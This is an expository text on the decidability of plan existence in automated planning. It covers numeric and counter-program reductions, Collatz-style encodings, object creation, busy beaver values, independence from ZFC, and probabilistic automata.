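Bylander's theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for plan existence only if P and PSPACE differ, which nearly all complexity theorists believe. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that they differ, since PSPACE contains NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still treated P versus NP as open on 24 November, and P versus PSPACE appears to be open as well. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP had fallen from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new proofs raised it to 96%.

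The results for the harder classes do not depend on this question. Theorems from the 1960s show that strictly more problems can be solved in exponential time than in polynomial time, and strictly more with exponential memory than with polynomial memory. So no polynomial-time algorithm can decide plan existence for action schemas with delete effects, or for uncertain effects under any of the three kinds of observation. For plain facts and definite effects, plan existence is decidable in polynomial time if P = PSPACE, though writing out the plan for the 60-digit counter would still take 10¹⁸ steps.

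## Worlds without a bound, where planning can imitate any computer

A search through a finite world always ends because it runs out of new states. But a short task description can also produce infinitely many states, as in the depot where a robot brings in or takes away two crates at a time. Plan existence can still be decidable in such a world, and for the depot a parity test is enough. It becomes undecidable when states can store a computer's entire memory and actions can test what is stored. A planning task can then carry out any program, one action per step, so deciding whether a plan exists means deciding whether the program halts.

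### Chapman's theorems and their correction

The best-known early results come from a 1987 paper by David Chapman about a planner called TWEAK. Chapman translated any Turing machine and its input into a planning task, with a constant (a name for an object) for each tape cell. The task therefore needs infinitely many constants and an infinite start state, which lists the order of the cells and marks nearly all of them as blank. Chapman acknowledged that this made the theorem weaker than it looked, and left open whether planning is decidable when the start state is finite.

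Another of Chapman's theorems drops the infinite start state but allows actions whose effects "are a function of their input situations". Several researchers, including Erol and colleagues, at first took this to mean conditional effects, where one action does different things in different states. Conditional effects make no difference to decidability. For example, two ordinary actions with the preconditions "the light is on" and "the light is off" can replace a switch that toggles a light. An action that depends on k conditions becomes at most 2ᵏ ordinary actions, one for each combination of true and false conditions. Chapman's proof instead relies on actions that raise and lower two counters with no upper limit, so the task needs infinitely many names for numbers.

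A ground term is a name without variables. One constant and one function symbol can produce infinitely many ground terms. For example, if s(x) stands for the number after x, the terms 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on name all the whole numbers. In their short 1992 paper, Erol and colleagues said that planning is decidable exactly when there are finitely many ground terms. Their longer analysis adds some exceptions. In the following table, "semi-decidable" means semi-decidable but not decidable.

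| Function symbols | Infinitely many constants | Infinite start state | Deletes or negated preconditions | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | yes or no | yes or no | semi-decidable |
| yes | no | no | no, and no circular dependencies between facts | decidable |
| no | yes | yes | yes or no | semi-decidable |
| no | yes | no | yes | semi-decidable |
| no | yes | no | no | decidable |
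| no | no | no | yes or no | decidable |

With function symbols, plan existence is undecidable even if actions delete nothing and have at most one precondition each, which must be positive. In finite worlds, the same restrictions make the problem very easy. Function symbols let a single fact hold a machine's whole configuration, such as config(1, s(s(0)), 0) for "line 1, first counter at two, second at zero". An action needs only this fact as its precondition, and it adds the fact for the next configuration. Old configurations can stay in the state because they do no harm. Erol and colleagues prove the result by showing that planning without deletes or negated preconditions is equivalent to logic programming, where rules derive new facts from old ones. Their proof also implies that the problem can remain undecidable when the start state and the actions are fixed. For some fixed choice, the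 fact "program p halts" is achievable for exactly those programs p that halt.

Circular dependencies allow such a chain of facts to continue forever. If one can rank the kinds of fact so that each action adds only facts ranked higher than its preconditions, no chain is longer than the number of ranks, and plan existence is decidable.

Chapman's open question concerns tasks with infinitely many constants but a finite start state and no function symbols. An action can introduce a constant that no fact mentions yet only if its positive preconditions don't involve that constant. Without deletes or negated preconditions, a constant already in the task would work equally well, so a planner can ignore all the others and the world is effectively finite. But with a negated precondition such as "cell x is not in use", eventually only a fresh constant satisfies it. A plan can then keep taking new cells,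 as a Turing machine does with its tape, and plan existence is undecidable.

### A program as a planning task

It is easier to follow how planning imitates a computer when the variables are numeric. Helmert translates programs that work on counters, as two-counter machines do. Each line of a program either adds one to a counter and goes to a given line, or tests a counter. If the tested counter is zero, the program goes to one line. Otherwise, it subtracts one from the counter and goes to another.

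The following three-line program doubles the number in counter a and leaves the result in counter b:

1. If a is 0, halt. Otherwise, lower a by one and go to line 2.
2. Raise b by one and go to line 3.
3. Raise b by one and go to line 1.

The planning task has two numeric variables, a and b, and one finite variable, "line", with the values 1, 2, 3 and "halt". Each raising instruction becomes one action, and each test becomes two.

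| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| finish | line is 1, a = 0 | line becomes halt |
| lower a | line is 1, a > 0 | a falls by 1, line becomes 2 |
| first raise of b | line is 2 | b rises by 1, line becomes 3 |
| second raise of b | line is 3 | b rises by 1, line becomes 1 |

The goal is for "line" to have the value "halt". If a starts at 2 and b at 0, the task has a plan with seven actions:

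| Step | Action | Line | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | lower a | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | first raise of b | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | second raise of b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | lower a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | first raise of b | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | second raise of b | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | finish | halt | 0 | 4 |

Exactly one action is applicable in each state before the last, so the only possible sequence of actions is the program's run. If the program halts after t steps, the corresponding t actions are a plan. If it never halts, no sequence of actions reaches the goal.

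If line 3 raises a instead of b, then after each round a is back at 2 and b is one higher than before. The program runs forever, the task has infinitely many reachable states, and no plan exists. A person can see this quickly for such a short program, but an algorithm that could decide whether a plan exists for every program would also decide the halting problem.

The same translation turns a program with k lines into at most 2k actions. It therefore reduces the halting problem to plan existence for these tasks, so plan existence is undecidable. This holds even though actions change numbers only by one, preconditions only compare numbers with zero, and the goal involves no numbers.

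### Which kinds of arithmetic cause undecidability

In 2002 Helmert studied how much arithmetic a planning problem can include before the existence of a plan becomes undecidable. He distinguished six kinds of numeric condition for goals, the same six for preconditions, and twelve kinds of effect. These give 432 combinations, which fall into four groups. The number of variables is unlimited.

| Effects on numeric variables | Plan existence is decidable exactly when |
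|---|---|
| none, or only setting variables to constants | always |
| raising by constants, with or without setting to constants | no precondition compares variables with each other, and the goal has no polynomial in several variables |
| raising and lowering by constants, with or without setting to constants | preconditions don't mention numbers, and the goal has no polynomial in several variables |
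| replacing values by polynomials of old values | neither preconditions nor goal mention numbers |

All the undecidable combinations remain semi-decidable, and they stay undecidable if conditions may only test whether two values are equal or unequal.

Whether a plan exists is undecidable when goals can contain polynomials, even if each action only raises one variable by 1 and has no preconditions. For example, if the goal is x² − 2y² = 7 and both variables start at 0, raising x three times and y once reaches the goal. In general, such a task has a plan if and only if its equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations.

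If effects can multiply, the goal a = b is enough, because Post's tiles can be expressed as arithmetic. Laying a tile whose upper word is 110 multiplies a by 1,000 and adds 110. If its lower word is 11, the same action multiplies b by 100 and adds 11. The matching row of tiles 3, 2, 3, 1 from the earlier example takes a through 110, 11001, 11001110 and 110011100, while b goes through 11, 1100, 110011 and 110011100. The variables end up equal because the two words match. Helmert uses the digits 1 and 2 so that no word starts with a zero.

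Even variables that can only increase can act as counters if preconditions can compare them. Each counter is the difference between two variables. Raising the first variable increases the counter, raising the second decreases it, and the counter is zero when the two are equal.

If preconditions only compare such rising variables with constants, a planner needs to track a variable's exact value only up to the largest constant. Further increases don't change whether any precondition holds, so a variable with finitely many values is enough. This stops working when actions can also lower numbers, because the planner then has to track how far a number must fall before a precondition holds again.

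If numeric conditions appear only in the goal, Helmert's algorithm first ignores the numbers and works on the finite part of the task. It lists all routes from start to goal that do not repeat a state, together with the loops that can be added to them. It then solves a system of whole-number equations and inequalities to find how often to take each loop. Suppose a robot gains 6 tokens on one loop, loses 4 on another and must end with exactly 7 more than it started with. If it takes the first loop m times and the second n times, then 6m − 4n must equal 7. This is impossible because 6m − 4n is always even, so the algorithm outputs "no".

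### Two numbers and one finite variable

The counter program uses two numeric variables and one finite variable with a value for each line. Helmert's version represents each line by a separate true-or-false fact, so the number of finite variables grows with the program. Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, in *Planning over Integers* (2023), also need only two numeric variables and one finite variable, but they use number theory instead of a program. Their actions can only add constants to numbers and compare one number at a time with a constant, but short sequences of them can multiply, divide and find remainders.

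Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under repeated application of the function that takes an even number n to n/2 and an odd number n to 3n + 1. In 1972 John Conway generalised this function by choosing a number p and, for each remainder i on division by p, two fractions aᵢ and bᵢ. The generalised function takes n to aᵢn + bᵢ, where i is the remainder of n, and the fractions must be such that the result is always a whole number. In 1987 Conway proved that for some function of this kind, no algorithm can decide for every starting number whether repeated application reaches 1. This holds whether or not Collatz's conjecture is true.

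The planning task stores the current number in x, uses a second number as a buffer, and has a control variable that is either idle or set to a remainder. It applies the function once as follows:

1. While the control is idle and x is at least p, subtract p from x and add 1 to the buffer. This leaves the remainder i in x and the quotient in the buffer.
2. Set the control to i and change x from i to aᵢ · i.
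3. While the buffer is above 0, subtract 1 from it and add aᵢ · p to x.
4. When the buffer is 0, add bᵢ to x and make the control idle again.

For Collatz's original function, p is 2. The table shows how six actions turn 5 into 3 · 5 + 1 = 16.

| Action | x | Buffer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 5 | 0 | idle |
| subtract 2 | 3 | 1 | idle |
| subtract 2 | 1 | 2 | idle |
| record remainder 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
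| add 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| add 6 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| add 1 | 16 | 0 | idle |

The goal is x = 1 with the buffer at 0 and the control idle. A plan exists if and only if the function eventually reaches 1. With Conway's undecidable function, no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists, even though the actions and the goal are fixed and only the starting value of x varies. Gnad and colleagues show that the problem remains undecidable if each action may change at most one of the two numbers, although the control variable then needs more values.

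### Two numbers and nothing else

Removing the finite variable makes the problem decidable, according to *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025). A state is then a point (x, y) on a grid. Each action moves the point by a fixed amount and can be applied only when the point is on the correct side of certain straight lines. These lines divide the plane into finitely many regions, and the same actions can be applied everywhere within a region.

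A plan may be able to leave a region at infinitely many points, but these points form regular patterns. The algorithm therefore searches over arithmetic progressions (sequences of points with equal steps between them) instead of single states. Helal and Lakemeyer illustrate this with a search that starts at (0, 0) and has two actions. "Up" requires x ≤ 0 and raises y by 1. "Slide" requires y ≥ 1, raises x by 1 and lowers y by 1.

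1. Only "up" is applicable at (0, 0), and it leads to (0, 1).
2. From (0, 1), the plan can apply "up" as often as it likes before using "slide" to leave the region where x ≤ 0. It can come out at (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on. The algorithm stores this infinite list as a starting point and a step of (0, 1).
3. Nothing is applicable at (1, 0). From the other points, only "slide" is applicable, and repeating it until y = 0 leads to (2, 0), (3, 0), (4, 0) and so on. This is a second progression, with a step of (1, 0).
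4. No action is applicable at any of these points, so the search ends.

The algorithm can now determine that (50, 0) is reachable and (50, −1) is not. Plain enumeration would never stop searching for (50, −1), because any plan can be extended with another "up".

Proving that this search always ends is harder. In some regions, a combination of actions can be repeated forever without leaving the region. The exits then include infinite progressions with a fixed step d along a line. The points on the line fall into d classes by their remainder modulo d, and once a progression covers a class from some point onwards, only finitely many points in that class are left to find. In other regions, such a combination can be repeated forever only in reverse, so the algorithm searches backwards from the goal.

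If neither kind of repetition is available, every route keeps circling the plane in the same direction, crossing the same lines repeatedly. If each circuit moves the crossing point further out, the search can stop once it has passed the goal. If some circuits move it outwards and others inwards, the progressions overlap and merge until there is nothing new to find on the line. Helal and Lakemeyer only sketch the proof of the final theorem, which combines these cases.

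The method fails with a finite variable because the variable creates several copies of the plane, and a plan can switch between them. Progressions that would overlap in one plane can stay separate in different copies. For example, the control variable in the Collatz task keeps the halving of even numbers separate from the tripling of odd ones. A third numeric variable can have the same effect.

| Numeric variables | Finite variables | Plan existence |
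|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | decidable |
| 2 | none | decidable |
| 2 | 1 | undecidable |
| 3 | none | undecidable |

When a task has only one changing number, the search can stop at a limit calculated from the task. Shleyfman, Gnad and Jonsson, in *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* (2023), first rescale the task so that the number is whole and starts at 0. Let L be one less than the smallest of 0 and the constants in the conditions, let U be one more than the largest of them, and let C be the largest change any action makes. If any plan exists, some plan keeps the number between L − 2C and U + 2C. Above U, no applicable action has an upper limit that matters, so a plan can reorder the actions taken there, alternating rises with falls so that the number doesn't climb far. The same argument works below L.

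This gives an answer for the depot without a parity test. The conditions mention 2 and 7 crates, and each action changes the number by 2, so the limits are −5 and 12. A search within them finds 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 crates but never 7, so it outputs "no".

### Setting bounds in advance

The most direct way to restore decidability is to give every numeric variable a minimum and a maximum, which makes the world finite. Gigante and Scala explain in *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning* (2023) that plan existence then becomes PSPACE-complete, as it is for planning with only true-or-false facts, provided the arithmetic needs only polynomial memory. Addition and multiplication meet this condition, but repeated exponentiation can produce numbers too long to write down. They also translate bounded numeric tasks into tasks with only true-or-false facts. Plans stay the same length if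 the target language allows conditional effects and conditions built with "and", "or" and "not".

The disadvantage is that "no" now means only that there is no plan within the bounds. In the doubling task, b has to reach 4. If b is limited to 3, a planner will correctly report that the bounded task has no plan, although the original has one with seven actions. No algorithm can calculate a sufficient bound for every task, because a finite search within those bounds would then decide whether any counter program halts.

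Large bounds also make numbers harder to encode. *Towards Practical Classical Planning Compilations of Numeric Planning* (Bonassi, Percassi and Scala, 2025) compares ways of writing numbers as facts. The usual method has a separate fact for each possible value, so a variable from 0 to 999,999 needs a million facts. Binary notation with a sign needs only 21, but the actions must then add numbers digit by digit. An extra fact records whether a number has gone out of range and, if so, blocks all further actions and the goal.

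Bonassi and colleagues tested these translations on problems from a recent planning competition. The binary version became practical when the language allowed axioms, which are rules that derive some facts from others instead of having actions set them. LAMA, a planner for tasks without numbers, was then competitive with the best numeric planners, and sometimes better, on tasks where numbers play a fairly small part.

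### Limiting which variables depend on each other

Shleyfman and colleagues leave numbers unbounded but restrict how variables interact. They draw a graph with an arrow from variable u to variable v if some action that changes v also has a precondition or effect on u. In the counter program, arrows go both ways between "line" and a, because the current line determines when a changes and the value of a determines which line comes next.

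Plan existence is in PSPACE if arrows only lead away from numeric variables. For example, a robot can fill or drain a water tank at any time, and some doors open only when the water is at certain levels. The limits that work for a single number also work here, because the robot can still reorder filling and draining above the highest level that matters.

If arrows only lead towards numeric variables, plan existence is decidable, and in PSPACE if the number of finite variables is fixed. For example, a score can rise or fall depending on the robot's location, provided that the robot's movements don't depend on the score. The algorithm goes through the possible orders in which a plan can pass between parts of the finite map and uses whole-number equations to limit how far the score needs to go.

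None of the standard test problems that Shleyfman and colleagues considered fits entirely into these fragments as currently written. Many have actions that change two numbers at once, such as a diagonal move on a grid, where removing the diagonal moves removes this obstacle. Shleyfman and colleagues suggest using the fragments mainly to guide search, by solving a simplified version of a task and using the result as an estimate for the original.

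Another approach is to work out how many times each action has to occur. *An Analysis of the Decidability and Complexity of Numeric Additive Planning* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2024) shows that planning is decidable whenever an algorithm can calculate these numbers. Its example is a trader who buys a product for 4 units of money and sells it for 5. Starting with 8 units, the trader can gain 2 by buying twice and then selling twice. With 7 units, the trader has to sell the first product before buying the second, since only 3 units are left after the first purchase. Equations can determine how many times to repeat an action in a row, but repetitions separated by other actions require a search, which may not end.

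In 2011, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a form of planning in which actions raise or lower numbers by unspecified positive amounts. Plan existence is decidable for these tasks because their numbers cannot serve as exact counters.

### Actions that create new objects

A world can also grow without numbers or function symbols if actions create objects. The standard planning language requires a fixed list of objects, so whoever writes a task must decide in advance how many a plan might need. *Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) extends the language so that effects can create and remove objects. The researchers also adapted an existing planner, Powerlifted, and found that its performance improved.

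When actions can create objects, plan existence is semi-decidable, but it becomes decidable if there is a limit on how many objects can exist at the same time. A plan can still reach infinitely many states by repeatedly removing objects and creating new ones. However, two states that differ only in the names of created objects allow the same continuations, and with a limited number of objects there are finitely many states up to renaming. For example, a warehouse with room for ten parcels can handle an endless stream of them, but it has only finitely many arrangements if the parcels' names are ignored. Soutchanski and Liu (2026) study tasks that combine object creation with numeric variables and incomplete knowledge of the start state.

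*Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* (Corrêa, 2025) proves that planning remains undecidable even when actions can create objects and add facts but never delete facts. By contrast, planning is decidable when a task has infinitely many constants, a finite start state and no deletes or negated preconditions. There, an action can always reuse an old constant, whereas creating an object guarantees a new one, as applying a function symbol does. The result also affects planners that ignore deletes to guide their search, because with object creation even the simplified task may keep them searching forever.

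## One instance against a whole class

The undecidability results for unbounded worlds all concern infinite classes of tasks. They do not make any single task undecidable, because a class that contains only one task is always decidable.

### Two programs, one of them right

Any single planning task, however large its world, either has a plan or has none. So either a program that prints "yes" and halts or one that prints "no" and halts gives the right answer for that task, even though both ignore their input.

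We can't tell from this argument which program is right. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Turing machine with 744 states that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. The machine can be translated into a planning task that has a plan if and only if the hypothesis is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The task therefore has no plan, and the program that prints "no" is right, though nobody could have known that before the proof.

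The argument assumes that a task either has a plan or has none, even if nobody can tell which. Constructive mathematicians reject this assumption, because they accept "A or B" only when they have a way to find out which holds. Computability theory normally uses classical logic, which allows it.

A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm can correctly answer all of its infinitely many instances. In the planning tasks that Gnad and colleagues built from Conway's function, only the starting number varies. For each starting number, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct, but no single program is correct for every starting number.

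### Finitely many tasks

The same argument works for any finite class. Three tasks have 2³ = 8 possible lists of yes-or-no answers, and for each list there is a program that looks the answers up. One of the eight programs is right about all three tasks. A class with a million tasks needs a longer list but is decidable for the same reason.

This applies to a planner that is only given tasks up to a fixed size. Suppose each task has finitely many actions and a description of at most L characters. There are finitely many such descriptions, so the shortest plans for the solvable tasks have a maximum length, B(L). A planner that tries every sequence of up to B(L) actions, and outputs "no" if it finds no plan, is right about every task in the class.

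In a finite world with n facts, any task that has a plan has one with at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. For tasks that can imitate any computer, no algorithm can calculate B(L), or even an upper bound on it, from L, because searching up to that bound would decide the whole infinite class. A size limit therefore guarantees that a correct planner exists but doesn't provide a way to write one. A limit on the number of states, like the one set by a real computer's finite memory, is more useful because it gives a computable search limit.

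### Four questions about halting

People often confuse four questions about whether a program halts. For example, a program might take a positive whole number, repeatedly apply Collatz's rule (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add 1) and halt when it reaches 1.

| General question | For the Collatz program |
|---|---|
| Does the program halt on this input? | Does 27 reach 1? |
| Does it halt on every input? | Does every positive whole number reach 1? |
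| Can a given axiom system prove the answer? | If a number never reaches 1, do the axioms imply that it never does? |
| Can anyone find out in practice? | Does anyone have enough time, memory or mathematical insight to settle it? |

Starting from 27, the sequence climbs to 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps, so the corresponding planning task has a plan. A sequence that never reached 1 would either enter another loop or grow without limit. A program that stores earlier numbers would detect a loop and could output "no". If the sequence grew without limit, the program would run forever, and only a mathematical argument could settle the question.

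Collatz's conjecture is that the program halts on every input. Computers have confirmed this for all starting numbers up to 2.36 × 10²¹, but the conjecture remains open. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on proofs, lists a partial result by Lech Mazur from September 2026. According to this result, there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every large enough X, at least cX of the starting numbers n below X reach 1 within 10.46 · ln n steps. The result does not show whether any particular number chosen in advance reaches 1.

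Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder than the halting problem, because it is not even semi-decidable. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a program q that takes a number n and runs p on x for n steps. If p is still running then, q halts. If p has stopped, q enters an endless loop. So q halts on every n if and only if p never halts on x. A program that eventually recognised every program that halts on all inputs would therefore also recognise every p and x for which p runs forever, which is impossible.

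If a program halts, any axiom system with basic arithmetic can prove that it does, because the run is a finite calculation that one can write out. If the program runs forever, the system may be unable to prove it.

**Practice.** A program can halt after too many steps for anyone to watch it finish. Let T(k) be a tower of k tens, so that T(2) = 10¹⁰ and T(3) is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes a six-state Turing machine, found in June 2025, that halts after more than T(T(T(8))) steps. People know it halts because they proved it. The answer to the practical question can also change over time, as it did for the Riemann machine in November 2026.

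### A task that has a plan only if set theory is inconsistent

The standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, are the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms (ZF) together with the axiom of choice. Nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from them. An axiom system is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC, and few mathematicians expect anyone to.

A program can search for a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC by generating all finite texts in order of length and checking each one. It halts if it finds such a proof. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but they follow a few patterns that a program can recognise, so the check is mechanical. This program can be translated into a planning task, with one action per step, that has a plan if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

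If ZFC is consistent, this task has no plan, but ZFC cannot prove that it has none:

1. The task has a plan if and only if the search program halts, and the program halts if and only if ZFC proves 0 = 1.
2. ZFC can prove both of these equivalences, since they involve only elementary reasoning about finite texts and finite sequences of actions.
3. Therefore, if ZFC proved that the task has no plan, it would also prove its own consistency.
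4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with basic arithmetic and mechanically recognisable axioms cannot prove its own consistency.
5. So if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that the task is unsolvable.

The fourth step is the least obvious, but it follows from considering a program that searches for proofs about itself. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine M that halts if it finds a proof, in a given axiom system, that M never halts. If M halts, the system proves that M never halts. It also proves that M halts, because the finite run can be checked within the system, so the system is inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, M never halts and the system cannot prove this.

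This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the system, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, M never halts". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove that M never halts, which a consistent system cannot do.

Even if ZFC is consistent, it could still prove the false statement that the task has a plan. Ruling this out requires the slightly stronger assumption that ZFC proves no false statements about which programs halt. On that assumption, ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that the task has a plan, so logicians call the statement independent of ZFC.

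The task still has a definite answer, even though that answer is independent of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the answer is "no", and the program that prints "no" decides the task. Independence means only that this answer does not follow from the ZFC axioms. It does follow from some stronger systems, such as ZFC plus an axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set. But the same construction then produces another task whose unsolvability the stronger system cannot prove.

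If the question of whether a task has a plan is independent of ZFC, the correct answer is still that it has none, because ZFC could prove that a plan existed by checking it. Adding "this task has a plan" to a consistent ZFC as a new axiom would then create no contradiction, but it would not make any actual sequence of actions a plan.

### How small such a task can be

In May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed the first explicit Turing machine whose running forever ZFC cannot prove, assuming suitable consistency hypotheses. It had 7,918 states when Aaronson announced it in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, and the published version has 7,910. The construction relies on a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. As BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* points out, Friedman has not published a proof of the result it needs. Later machines avoid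 this by searching directly for a contradiction in set theory. The wiki's list of records includes these:

| Date | Who found the machine | States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | 7,910 |
| May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 748 |
| August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | 636 |
| August 2025 | Andrew Wade | 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | 254 |
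| 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | 230 |
| 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | 215 |

The last three have computer-checked proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof-checking language. The recent machines are based on ZF, without the axiom of choice. This makes no difference, because a theorem by Joseph Shoenfield implies that ZF can prove that a machine runs forever exactly when ZFC can.

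In November 2026 theHigherGeometer drew attention to an even smaller machine, with 192 states, that halts if and only if a different set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is equivalent in strength to systems that ZFC can prove consistent, so ZFC can prove that this machine never halts, and the machine therefore does not lower the record for ZFC.

The 215-state machine can be encoded as a fairly short planning task. It uses two tape symbols, so its table has 430 lines. If function symbols let a single fact hold the whole configuration, each line needs only two action schemas, one for moving onto tape already represented in that fact and one for moving onto new blank tape. The task therefore needs at most 860 schemas, each with one precondition, and a start state with one fact. At 50 characters per schema, its description is about 43,000 characters long.

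A size limit of 50,000 characters would therefore not exclude this task. Only finitely many tasks fall below that limit, so some planner is right about all of them. But if ZFC proves no false statements about which programs halt, it cannot prove that any particular planner is right about them all. If it could, that proof and a record of the planner's run on this task would together settle the task in ZFC.

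### The fifth Busy Beaver number

For small enough Turing machines, people have determined whether each one halts. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when it starts on a tape of zeros. Tibor Radó introduced this function in 1962 as part of the "Busy Beaver game". Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. Therefore, no algorithm can calculate S(n) for every n, although each value is a definite whole number.

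The first four busy beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum. An online collaboration that began in 2022 proved it in 2024 using the Coq proof assistant.

There are more than 16 trillion five-state machines. Many behave identically because they differ only in the names of their states or in parts of the table that they never use. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the proof reduces the total to 181,385,789 machines and applies a series of deciders to each. Deciders are algorithms that determine whether machines in certain families halt. Most deciders that prove a machine runs forever look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one but no halting one,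 and has no step leading out of it. The parity test for the depot works the same way, with the even numbers as the set.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. Xu (2024) devoted a whole paper, *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, to showing that another never halts, and the Coq version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, records that Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the five-state proof into Lean in July 2026. The translation was complete by 25 July.

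If each five-state machine becomes a planning task with one action per step, a planner can safely output "no" once it has ruled out plans of up to 47,176,870 actions. Someone could have written this planner in 1989, and it would have been right about every task, but nobody could prove that for another 35 years.

### Six states

Nobody knows the value of S(6). In September 2026, BusyBeaverWiki reported that 964 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines once. An informal list in January had 1,314.

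Further work on deciders may not be enough, because whether some of these machines halt depends on difficult problems in number theory. One of them, Antihydra, discovered in June 2024, in effect follows a sequence that starts at 8 and goes from each number n to 3n/2, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, and so on. The machine halts if, at any point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

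Each even number adds 2 to a score, and each odd number subtracts 1. The machine halts if the score reaches −1. After the ten numbers above, the score is 11. If later numbers were even or odd at random with equal probability, the score would rise by half a point per step on average, and its chance of ever falling to −1 would be about 0.3%. That chance shrinks as the score rises. But the sequence is not random, and nobody has proved that its odd and even numbers stay balanced enough to keep the score above −1. BusyBeaverWiki noted in February 2026 that probabilistic arguments like this one suggested an answer for all but one of the six-state machines known to pose such problems.

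These obstacles don't show that the value of S(6) is independent of ZFC. The proof for five states uses only methods available in ZF. If ZF is consistent and proves no false statements about halting, the 215-state machine implies that ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) for any n ≥ 215. We don't know where between 5 and 215 ZF stops being able to prove the value, though Aaronson has conjectured that it already cannot do so for S(20).

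S(215) is still a definite number, and a program with that number built in would decide halting for every 215-state machine. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with the related observation that the axioms of elementary arithmetic could prove ZF consistent if the true value of S(215) were added to them. The proof would consist of checking that the 215-state machine had not halted after S(215) steps.

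## Plans that must succeed with a given probability

Counter programs make plan existence undecidable only because their worlds have infinitely many states. When actions have random effects, planning can be undecidable even in a world with a handful of states. A plan may then have no certain outcome, so the threshold problem is to decide whether some plan reaches the goal with probability above a given number λ, such as 1/2 or 0.99. This problem is undecidable for an agent that cannot observe the state while it acts. Without probabilities, planning for such an agent is hard but decidable.

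### A plan as a word for an automaton

A robot without sensors must open a closed gate using two buttons. The "open" button opens a closed gate with probability 1/2 and does nothing to an open one. The "close" button closes an open gate with probability 1/2 and does nothing to a closed one. If the gate is open with probability p, pressing "open" changes p to (1 + p)/2, and pressing "close" changes it to p/2. The plan "open, open, close" therefore succeeds with probability 3/8.

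| Step | Action | Chance that the gate is open | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | open | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | open | 3/4 | 0.11 |
| 3 | close | 3/8 | 0.011 |

The robot's plan, a fixed sequence of actions, is much like a word that a machine reads letter by letter. A probabilistic finite automaton is a machine of this kind with finitely many states. Each letter has a matrix whose entry in row s and column t is the probability of moving from state s to state t. A row vector π gives the probability of starting in each state, and a column vector f has a 1 for every accepting state and a 0 for every other. If M₁, …, Mₘ are the matrices of a word's letters in order, the automaton accepts the word with probability

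π · M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₘ · f.

The emptiness problem is to decide whether the set of words that a probabilistic automaton accepts with probability above λ is empty. If letters represent actions and accepting states represent goal states, the words in this set are exactly the blind plans that succeed with probability above λ. The threshold problem for a blind agent is therefore the emptiness problem with "yes" and "no" swapped. Preconditions cause no difficulty, because an action whose preconditions fail can lead to a dead-end state.

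Michael Rabin introduced these automata in 1963, and Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that their emptiness problem is undecidable. Rote found that later authors almost always credit the result to a 1971 book by Azaria Paz. The threshold problem is still semi-decidable when all the probabilities are fractions, since a program can calculate each plan's chance of success exactly.

### Two states, infinitely many beliefs

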